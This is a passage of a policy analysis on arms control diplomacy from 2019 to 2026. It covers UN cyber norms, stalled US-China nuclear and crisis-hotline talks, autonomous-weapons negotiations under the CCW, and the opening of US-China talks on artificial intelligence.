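Despite the war, a second open-ended working group (OEWG) adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025. The report (OEWG 2025) reaffirmed the eleven voluntary norms and recognised that states could develop more over time. It also set up what Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, calls the first permanent UN mechanism on cybersecurity. States reached consensus by leaving things out. ORF America's *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity* welcomed that states had not moved to negotiate a treaty, while Switzerland and others regretted that the report did not retain explicit language on the laws of war.

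The new forum, the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in New York in July 2026. Its agenda includes possible future binding obligations "if appropriate", and it takes every decision by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. The main positions had changed little by the debate on 22 July, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

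| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New binding rules | Opposes any text suggesting they are needed | Wants the voluntary norms made binding and has drafted a convention | Wants a new legal instrument and considers the Russian draft a good basis |
| Existing international law | Sufficient | Does not apply automatically and in full | UN Charter applies; the laws of war need more caution |
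| Main complaint | Treaty advocates reopen settled questions | Voluntary rules cannot guarantee compliance | Some major powers apply the rules selectively |

The American delegate said the United States would not let others use the discussion of law as "a stalking horse for treaty-making", according to a second United Nations transcript. Ukraine, Israel and South Korea also opposed a new treaty, and the European Union considered existing law adequate. Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Algeria supported binding rules.

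Many governments belonged to neither camp. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying existing law and later adding to it. Kiribati, whose three delegates handled all of its cyber policy, asked for patience. Its delegate said that negotiating the cybercrime convention had consumed nearly all the country's capacity for three years, and that its networks were "not one day better defended" afterward. For small states, negotiating even a worthwhile treaty may be a poor use of the few officials they have.

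Rivals find it easier to agree on contact points. At the July session, Russia called for improvements to the UN's directory of officials whom governments can reach during an incident, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian information-security association NAIIS. The forum's expert groups are due to discuss threats to critical infrastructure, including those that AI makes worse, when they meet from 7 to 11 December 2026.

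### Would Russia keep its own treaty?

France's delegate complained in July that the strongest supporters of a new treaty were "trampling existing international law underfoot". Some evidence supports this charge. Western governments have blamed Russia for the attack on Ukraine's power grid, for NotPetya, and for disabling the Viasat satellite network on the morning of the 2022 invasion. Russia also broke the INF Treaty, which had far better verification than any cyber agreement could have.

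These cases do not prove that Moscow's proposals are insincere. No treaty existed for Russia to violate, and a government may break voluntary norms while still wanting binding ones that apply to everyone, itself included. Russia has also sought binding rules for 28 years, which suggests that propaganda is not its only motive. American conduct invites a similar charge, since Stuxnet damaged another country's industrial plant in peacetime, though six years before the norms existed.

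Russia's delegate argued in July that voluntary norms are inadequate because nothing guarantees that states will follow them. He then rejected proposals for states to report to one another on how they follow the norms, saying this would be inconsistent with the UN Charter. A government that wanted reliable limits would have reason to welcome such reports, even incomplete ones. Russia says that only treaty obligations can be "implemented" and that the norms must become binding first. The United States wants states to carry out the norms but opposes making them law. It has therefore never had to decide how much it would show a Russian inspector, and the Russian and Chinese proposals of 2011 did not provide for inspections.

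## China and talks on nuclear forces and military crises, 2019 to 2026

The United States has sought nuclear talks with China, much as Russia has sought a cyber treaty with the United States for 28 years. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration asked China to join American and Russian talks on long-range nuclear forces, and China declined. China held one round of nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, then suspended the talks eight months later. It has also repeatedly closed and reopened the channels between the two armed forces. These closures are the best evidence that China uses talks as leverage, because a telephone line needs no inspections and so a dispute over inspections can't explain them.

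### The invitation to Vienna

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and was due to expire in February 2021. The Trump administration wanted China included in any agreement that followed. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020, China did not attend, and the American envoy, Marshall Billingslea, published a photograph of empty seats behind Chinese flags.

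Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, answered two weeks later. He called the American pressure a ploy and said China would "be happy to participate the next day" if the United States came down to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen (Associated Press, 2020). He also said Washington wanted "a free hand in seeking military superiority" (China Daily, 2020).

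Fu did offer to discuss strategic stability and nuclear risk reduction in talks among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet*. The State Department replied by welcoming China's "commitment to engage" and recommending bilateral meetings.

China had no obvious treaty to join. CNN (2020) cited an estimate of about 320 Chinese warheads from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Thomas Countryman, a former American official, told a House subcommittee in July 2019 that applying New START's limits to China meant either that Washington would approve a fivefold increase in China's stockpile or that the United States and Russia would cut their deployed forces to China's level (the Arms Control Association's *China’s Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New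 START*). Neither option was likely to appeal to Washington, so Fu had some reason to doubt the invitation.

In 2021 the Biden administration accepted a Russian proposal to extend New START without China (Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft, *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, 2024), so China's participation was evidently not essential. The earlier American demand that China join may have been what Nogee called a "joker", a condition included because the other side would reject it. However, the American officials who expected China's arsenal to grow were right.

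### A smaller arsenal

China's first public argument against joining nuclear disarmament talks is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. On 16 October 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China's force was not of the same order as the other two and that asking it to join the talks was unfair and unreasonable, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. SIPRI estimated that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Vesti.az, an Azerbaijani news site. The American and Russian totals include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so the gap in usable weapons is narrower than the gap in totals.

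Chinese officials add that the countries with the largest arsenals have a duty to cut first. They also cite the pledge China made after its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, repeated both points at the United Nations in October 2026, calling for "drastic and substantive reductions" by the state with the largest arsenal (Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026)).

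China's argument about the size of its arsenal is reasonable, since the United States would not accept a treaty that left it with an eighth of a rival's warheads. But China's arsenal has nearly doubled since Fu spoke, and Chinese officials still make the same argument. They have not said publicly what ratio short of equality would be fair. In his essay for the volume with Arbatova and van Hooft, Perkovich writes that Xi Jinping would need to state the conditions under which he would consider restraint.

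### Why a small force depends on secrecy

Western and Chinese analysts usually add a motive that Chinese diplomats leave out. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) quotes Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who says that Beijing puts "building its retaliatory capability" ahead of reassurance and keeps "a high level of secrecy".

Secrecy matters more to a small force, as an invented example shows. Suppose a rival attacks first, destroys a share of a country's warheads on the ground, and has missile defences that can stop 50 of those fired back.

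| Warheads before the attack | Get through if the rival destroys 80% | Get through if the rival destroys 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 250 | 100 |

Disclosures that helped a rival find another tenth of a country's nuclear force would leave a small force, but not a large one, unable to retaliate. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore harsher for China than for the United States or Russia. Soviet leaders had a similar reason to hide their shortage of bombers in 1955.

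Fear of disclosure cannot fully explain China's refusal to negotiate. In 2021 American researchers using commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China. A limit on silos would have needed no inspectors, just as SALT I needed none, and would have revealed little that Washington could not already see. China has not proposed such a limit. Like the Soviet Union in 1967, it was building up its forces, and a limit would have held it in second or third place.

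James Lewis, writing for CSIS in 2019, judged that China had passed the United States in certain intermediate-range missiles, partly because the INF Treaty had bound the United States but not China. A broad agreement could therefore have ended China's lead in those missiles while freezing its inferiority in warheads. Lewis added that China was suspicious of arms control because it had little experience of it and no record of agreements to build on. He expected China to become more interested in talks if the United States began to build competing weapons.

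### One round of talks

On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, Fu's successor, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, in Washington. It was the first such meeting in years, held nine days before Presidents Biden and Xi were to meet in California. They issued no joint statement. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why* (Kulacki, 2024) reports that the Americans had hoped to learn about China's present and future forces, and that a senior official complained that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese apparently saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". The following January, SpaceWar reported that a White House official was still urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on risk reduction.

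On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would hold off on another round of nuclear talks. He blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing considers its territory. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. The two largest, both approved in June 2024, were one for F-16 spare parts and one for drones and loitering munitions. Congress had also appropriated $2 billion in military financing in April.

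The sales only partly explain the timing. In August 2023 the Biden administration offered Taiwan military financing of a kind normally reserved for sovereign states, yet Chinese officials still came to Washington for talks three months later. By the time of the June packages, China had already left the American proposals unanswered for months.

Kulacki thinks wider distrust also contributed to the suspension. Lin had complained of damaged "political mutual trust", which Kulacki connects with American tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. He also describes an unofficial meeting in Shanghai four months after the Washington talks, where Chinese experts said their country wanted a credible ability to retaliate and was not seeking parity. One long-standing Chinese participant said afterwards that he had "lost heart". Kulacki considers it highly likely that such opinions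 reached the leadership and influenced the suspension, though he infers this from the participants' standing.

### Leverage or distrust?

A government that suspends talks to gain leverage in another dispute can resume them once that dispute eases. Distrust lasts longer, because a government may still expect its rival to break or exploit any agreement. It is hard to tell the two motives apart from a single statement, because a government seeking leverage will also talk about broken trust. It is easier when the government has suspended talks several times.

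| Date | China's action | Dispute at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Cancelled three military channels | House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023 |
| February 2023 | Refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin | American shooting down of a Chinese balloon | Same |
| July 2024 | Suspended nuclear talks | Arms sales to Taiwan | No further bilateral round by December 2026 |
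| November 2024 | Defence minister declined to meet Austin | Arms sales to Taiwan | Defence ministers met on 31 October 2025 |

In August 2022 China cancelled defence policy talks, meetings on safety at sea and calls between regional commanders. In the same announcement it suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal migration and drugs. These subjects have no military secret or technical feature in common, which is strong evidence that China was using the suspensions as leverage. China kept the military channels shut when Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked to reopen them in June 2023, according to Telangana Today. It reopened them after the leaders' meeting that November, although the ships and aircraft had not changed.

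The nuclear talks did not recover as military contact did. In September 2024, two months after suspending the nuclear talks, China allowed a call between an American regional commander and his counterpart in southern China, the first since the break in military contact. That November, China's defense minister declined a meeting with the United States, which Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, describes as the first breakdown in a year. Military contact later recovered, but by late 2026 Trump and Xi had held three substantial meetings in a year without restarting the bilateral nuclear talks.

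China therefore seems to have used the nuclear talks as leverage partly because it placed little value on them. Washington wanted information about Chinese forces that Beijing was reluctant to give. By breaking off the talks, China could protest US arms sales to Taiwan while giving up almost nothing. The sales continued, and that October Washington approved another package worth about $2 billion.

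The United States has used talks in the same way. It broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Haenle (2021) notes in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* that the Trump administration also abandoned a regular diplomatic and security dialogue with China in 2019. He counts 41 exchanges between the two armed forces in 2014 and fewer than 20 a year under Trump.

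### Guardrails and seat belts

American officials tend to see a hotline as a way to keep accidents from escalating. If a fighter collides with a patrol aircraft, commanders can find out what happened before either side sends reinforcements. The model is the line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments used dozens of times. Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises". The United States and China set up a presidential link in 1998 and a defence telephone link in 2008, after years of American requests.

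In most crises since then, Chinese officials have not answered American calls in time. Freeman and McFarland recount that Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. After a fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Neither Defense Secretary Austin nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could reach his Chinese counterpart during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

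Many Chinese strategists object to a hotline, comparing it to a seat belt for a speeding driver. The United States sends ships and aircraft close to China's coast, and it may send more of them, and closer, if it can count on a telephone call to contain any accident. An agreed procedure for encounters might also imply that the patrols are legitimate. In 2021 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that Washington should not claim to want a hotline "while it keeps boosting its military presence" in the region. Haenle found that some Chinese scholars considered military contacts counterproductive because they reduced uncertainty that helped deter the Americans.

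The objection is coherent. Suppose that American forces make 100 patrols a year, that one patrol in fifty leads to a serious incident, and that one incident in ten escalates. There would then be an escalation every five years on average. A hotline that halved the chance of escalation would lengthen the interval to ten years. But if the Americans responded by doubling their patrols, the interval would fall back to five years, and China would have twice as many foreign aircraft off its coast. If patrols rose by only half, escalation would be less frequent than before the hotline, but China would still face more of the patrols it objects to. Chinese forces do not patrol off California on anything like this scale, so the benefits of a safety measure can be as one-sided as those of a weapons limit.

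Neither Freeman and McFarland nor the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* offers evidence that patrols increase when the hotlines work. The Jamestown study shows that this belief is common among Chinese scholars and describes other reasons for China's silence. Setting up a call takes several stages, with a 48-hour window for a reply. China's defence minister does not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Officers are also reluctant to speak to Americans without political approval.

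Bureaucracy does not fully explain China's silence, because Chinese and Indian units on their disputed border have at least six hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure. Beijing can let junior commanders talk when it wants them to. It also accepted American calls in the autumn of 2020, when it feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election and General Mark Milley wanted to reassure it. The Jamestown study infers that Chinese leaders answer only when they fear escalation. Wang Xue of Nanjing University describes silence as deliberate pressure, which fits Weisiger's point that an unanswered call signals resolve. An American commander would take a considerable risk by treating silence as a sign of calm, since it might also mean that officials in Beijing had not yet decided how to respond.

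Opinion on hotlines does not divide neatly by country. Hu Bo of Peking University thinks American superiority makes China less free to negotiate crisis rules, but he favours a direct line between regional commanders. An American commentary from Pacific Forum (2022) argued that another hotline would only create false hope. Freeman and McFarland suggest a text-based link, on which a Chinese officer could acknowledge a message without having to answer it. This would suit China's system, in which only the top leaders may reply.

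### What Washington would not discuss

While China stays silent about its forces, the United States still keeps missile defence off the agenda, although it directly affects whether a small force can retaliate. In the invented example, the smaller country would have sixty warheads left instead of ten if there were no missile defence. Perkovich recommends discussing limits on interceptors, both to test Chinese and Russian intentions and because the existing interceptors could not stop a large attack. Trump's plan for a much larger missile defence system, announced in 2025, made such limits less likely.

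Washington has also declined a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. China proposed such a promise between the five recognised nuclear powers in July 2024, the same month it suspended the bilateral talks. American governments have long worried that it would unsettle allies such as Japan and South Korea, which count on the possibility of an American nuclear response to a conventional attack. Washington also doubts that China would keep its pledge if it were losing a war, and nobody can verify a promise about future decisions.

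Each government was asking the other to adopt its own practice, so neither request required much change from the government making it. The United States, which publishes far more about its nuclear forces than China does, asked for transparency. China, which already had a no-first-use policy, asked for a no-first-use treaty.

### After New START

Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian long-range warheads. The expiry removed the limits that Countryman thought China could not sensibly join. It also made China's main condition harder to meet, because the two larger powers were now free to add weapons.

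Military contacts moved faster. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces and to sign a memorandum on the subject (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). They also agreed on a channel for incidents involving AI. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for the fourth session of a crisis communications working group. China's defence ministry described the group as a way to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation", and the Americans reported that it had discussed additional channels (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)). Talks on safety at sea and in the air followed in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November (China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative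 Agreement* (2026)).

None of the statements from these meetings mentions a signed memorandum. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the memorandum, a measure American officials had sought for years. The agreement fits the pattern that Freeman and McFarland describe, in which China negotiates crisis channels to repair relations and then leaves them unused in the next crisis.

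On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits or timetable. It resembles Fu's 2020 offer but leaves out Britain and France. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi, in his remarks before the meeting, did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control. Only a month earlier, Li and Mao had both told the United States to cut first, so it is too soon to call this a change of policy.

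Trump was more specific that morning, telling Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing to do for me". His description of a private exchange is weak evidence, and no Chinese official has confirmed it. If it is accurate, China has moved a long way from demanding equality, because such a cut would leave the United States with about 3,000 warheads, nearly five times China's 620. More than a thousand of the 2,000 could be warheads that the United States has already retired.

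## The major powers and a treaty on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014 but still disagree about which weapons the term covers. Most now want to negotiate rules, but the United States and Russia, rivals in most other disputes over arms, both oppose a treaty.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. People still build, load and deploy such a weapon, but nobody decides to strike a particular target at a particular moment. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, because a pilot watching through its camera makes that decision.

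Read literally, the definition covers weapons that armed forces have had for decades. The American Phalanx gun, in service on warships since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without a separate order, because a sailor would react too slowly. Israel's Harpy, an older drone, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Few governments want to ban the Phalanx. A treaty would have to distinguish it from machines that hunt people, and every government would want its own weapons permitted.

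China has proposed the narrowest definition. In a 2018 working paper, it listed five basic features of a lethal autonomous weapon. Under this definition, a drone that flies to a battlefield, searches for tanks with recognition software and attacks them without human approval would not qualify if its operator could call off the mission by radio.

| Feature in China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
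|---|---|
| Enough explosive to kill | Yes |
| No human intervention or control during the whole task | Doubtful, because the operator can call it off |
| No way to stop it once it starts | No |
| Kills regardless of conditions, setting or target | No, it looks for tanks |
| Learns, and gains abilities beyond what people expected | No, its software is fixed |

The drone is autonomous under the UN definition but not under China's. A ban on China's terms would exempt almost any weapon with a working off switch. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. In April 2018 China said it supported a ban on using such weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2022 paper, it called weapons with much the same features "unacceptable" and treated those that stay under human control as acceptable. Such a narrow ban would require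 China to give up almost nothing, so China's support for one is weak evidence that it is willing to accept limits. The ban might still be a useful first step, since more governments could accept it.

### One objection is enough

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the convention is a framework with five protocols, each on a different kind of weapon. The most recent protocol dates from 2003. Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the member states asked the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The phrase left open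 whether the result would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines.

The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In a body that votes, a government that opposes negotiations has to vote against them on the record, and other governments expect it to give reasons. Under consensus, it can object to the agenda or to a single word, without having to argue in public that machines should be free to choose whom to kill. Its objection also spares governments that privately agree with it from having to object themselves.

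Russia has used this method repeatedly. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, it refused to accept the agenda for a meeting of the experts, who had to meet informally instead.

There is also a reasonable case for requiring consensus, since a treaty that the main military powers reject would not cover most of the relevant weapons. In the 1990s, states frustrated with the CCW negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have never joined.

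### What the opponents argue

The United States argues that the law of war already governs these weapons and that autonomy can make attacks more humane. In a 2018 working paper, for example, it suggested that better-guided weapons could reduce civilian casualties. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each strike. In 2021 the American delegation in Geneva rejected a binding treaty and proposed a voluntary code of conduct.

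Supporters of a treaty reply that states did not have automated targeting decisions in mind when they wrote existing law. The law requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. A commander who sends a drone to look for tanks for several hours cannot know at launch whether the tank it finds will be next to a bus. The commander could limit the drone to a small area and a short time, but existing law does not specify how small or how short. The argument that existing law is sufficient is therefore stronger on who is responsible for an attack than on what that person must do beforehand.

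In a 2017 working paper, Russia called the lack of working examples of autonomous weapons the main problem in the discussion and said that civilian and military versions of the technology were hard to separate. By 2024 it was arguing in another paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. Jurist reports that Russia cited that paper again in November 2026. Russia did not become more willing to negotiate as working examples appeared, so its early argument that the technology was immature looks like a way to gain time.

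India has called a binding treaty premature. At early meetings it also asked that any outcome not widen the technology gap between states. It made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it refused to join because the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons. Israel asked other governments to keep an open mind, arguing that future systems might obey the law of war better than soldiers do. It also had an industry to protect, since it had been making and exporting the Harpy for years.

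None of these governments has based its diplomatic case on the loss of a military advantage, but official advisers in Washington have been more direct. In 2021 a commission that Congress had set up on AI and national security advised against joining a ban, partly because it did not expect Russia or China to keep their promises and thought compliance would be difficult to check.

### The votes in the General Assembly

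The UN General Assembly decides by majority and records how each state voted. Austria has led an annual resolution on autonomous weapons there since 2023. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes before the full Assembly. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The entries for individual countries show committee votes for 2023 and 2026 and full Assembly votes for 2024 and 2025.

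| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee | 164–5–8 | 161–3–13 | 156–5–8 | 163–5–9 |
| Full Assembly | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | — |
| United States | For | For | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | Not against |
| India | Against | Abstained | For or absent | Not against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |

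Support for the resolutions on autonomous weapons has held steady as they have asked for more. The 2025 text asked the CCW to finish its draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026 the First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists Belarus, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States as the five opponents.

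The main change was in Washington, and growing demands do not fully explain it. In 2024 the United States supported a separate resolution on military AI, which limited no weapon. The following year it voted against a similar one, which mainly added three days of informal discussions in Geneva. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". He links the vote to President Trump's aim of winning a race for dominance in AI. The administration changed between the two votes, with little change in military conditions. Domestic politics therefore explains why the United States stopped supporting even weak texts, but not its opposition to a treaty, which the Biden administration shared.

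### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which gave supporters of a treaty a draft to build on (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). Campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken the text (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, open negotiations on a binding protocol.

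Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The later bargaining took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed task shrank.

| Date | What states would have agreed to do |
|---|---|
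| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. A delegate who says this does not have to defend the policy, and other delegates cannot change it by arguing with him. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he bases part of his account on what delegates told him. The Associated Press reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks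 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). According to Løvold, both countries had weakened the text during the week, but the objections in the last hours came from Russia. The United States got an outcome it could accept without making the final objection itself.

The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the member states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", Jurist reports. The plan goes beyond the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument, but any state can still block a binding text at the end.

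### Texts that bind nobody

Governments that dislike treaties have had several voluntary texts they could endorse instead. The United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI carefully, review its legality and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but the declaration doesn't ban any weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on military AI, and each summit produced a document for governments to sign.

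| Text | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| American Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | No | No | No |

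Israel attended the summit in The Hague but did not sign its call to action. India signed neither that call nor the Seoul blueprint, and it has not endorsed the American declaration.

The texts provide for no inspections, so inspection cannot explain these refusals. Even a voluntary promise can cause problems for a government, because other states can quote it after an attack goes wrong and it may later become the basis of a treaty, as Russia wants for the UN's voluntary cyber norms. As with cyber rules, the promise may also constrain governments that take law seriously more than it constrains their rivals. At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead.

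Who wrote the text matters too. If China had endorsed the American declaration, it would have accepted Washington as the author of the rules. China declined to sign the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi Jinping agreed to much the same principle with President Biden. China therefore probably objected to something else in the document or to the forum.

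The American refusal in 2026 again followed the change of administration. The United States had signed the two earlier summit texts and written its own declaration, so it is unlikely to have considered the whole idea dangerous. Its refusal also weakens the claim that voluntary norms are a practical alternative to a treaty. The American delegation still recommended such norms at the review conference that November, nine months after its government had declined to sign a set of them.

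### Advantage, war and software

The usefulness of autonomous weapons seems to explain the deadlock better than one side's wish to preserve a lead. If that wish were the cause, the country that was behind should be asking for limits, as Russia has done with cyber weapons. Instead, the United States and Russia have both refused limits, and China has proposed a ban that would hardly limit anyone. Each country may expect to come out ahead or want the weapons for use against weaker opponents. The Associated Press similarly attributes the opposition to the leading developers' desire for fewer restrictions.

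The war in Ukraine has made autonomy more useful. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds before impact. Software that locks on to a target the pilot has already chosen lets the drone finish the attack. Software that also chooses the target goes a step further, but can use much of the same equipment.

Reports differ on how widely autonomous weapons have been used. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes their growing use, particularly of drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. But most drones in these wars have human pilots, and activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared only in select instances. In Gaza, Israel used software that recommended people and buildings to attack. Officers approved the strikes, and the magazine *+972* reported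 that this sometimes took about 20 seconds. The army said the software only helped its analysts. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover such a system, because a person still gives the order.

The major powers' refusal predates these wars, but the wars may have made smaller states more cautious. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine abstained when the full Assembly voted on the 2024 resolution. None of them had opposed the first resolution or abstained on it in committee a year earlier. Some may have objected only to the new resolution's plan for talks in New York, outside the CCW, and by 2025 only Poland was still abstaining. But in 2025 Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, so fear of invasion can make smaller states unwilling to give up weapons too.

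Verifying a limit on autonomy would be extremely hard. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, camera and explosive, and differ only in their software. The owner could install the autonomous mode the day after an inspection. The owner would also have to show inspectors the targeting code to prove that a drone always waits for a human order, and a rival that learned how the software recognises a tank could disguise its own tanks. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in general in their "dead zone", and autonomy makes the problem worse.

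But the difficulty of verification did not decide the outcome in Geneva. According to Løvold, the seven-state proposal contained no inspection scheme or even a list of prohibited weapons. Russia rejected the word "negotiate" before anyone could discuss how to check compliance. The United States prefers voluntary norms, which are just as hard to verify. Verification would become the main obstacle only if the major powers wanted limits.

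### Rules of conduct without inspectors

Supporters of a treaty can answer that the law of war has never depended on inspectors. Armies put the rule that soldiers must spare prisoners in their manuals, for example, and train soldiers to follow it. They also know that an enemy may retaliate if they break it.

This reply works better for some rules than for others. If a rule requires a person to approve every strike, the evidence of a breach is in the attacker's records, because an autonomous drone's attack may look the same from the ground as a piloted drone's. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed rules whose violations would be somewhat easier to detect. The rules would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit others to attacking military objects where no civilians are present.

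An enemy can also examine wreckage. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that the V2U, a Russian drone, carried a computer that let it find and choose targets itself. Such unilateral monitoring works only after an attack, and it shows what a drone could do more reliably than what it did. Still, it might reveal that a country was using banned weapons on a large scale.

The CCW has already produced one such rule. Its 1995 protocol bans the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and it has no inspectors. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all joined it. Few armies relied on blinding lasers when the ban was agreed, whereas Russia and Ukraine already use some autonomy in their drones.

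## The United States and China on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China have also discussed AI directly with each other, outside the UN meetings in Geneva. In November 2023 they agreed to talk. They met once, stopped for about two years and started again in 2026. Neither has publicly proposed a limit on how capable the other's models may become. They have discussed only risk reduction, so this case is mostly evidence about why rivals refuse to talk rather than why they refuse to disarm.

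### One meeting in Geneva

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

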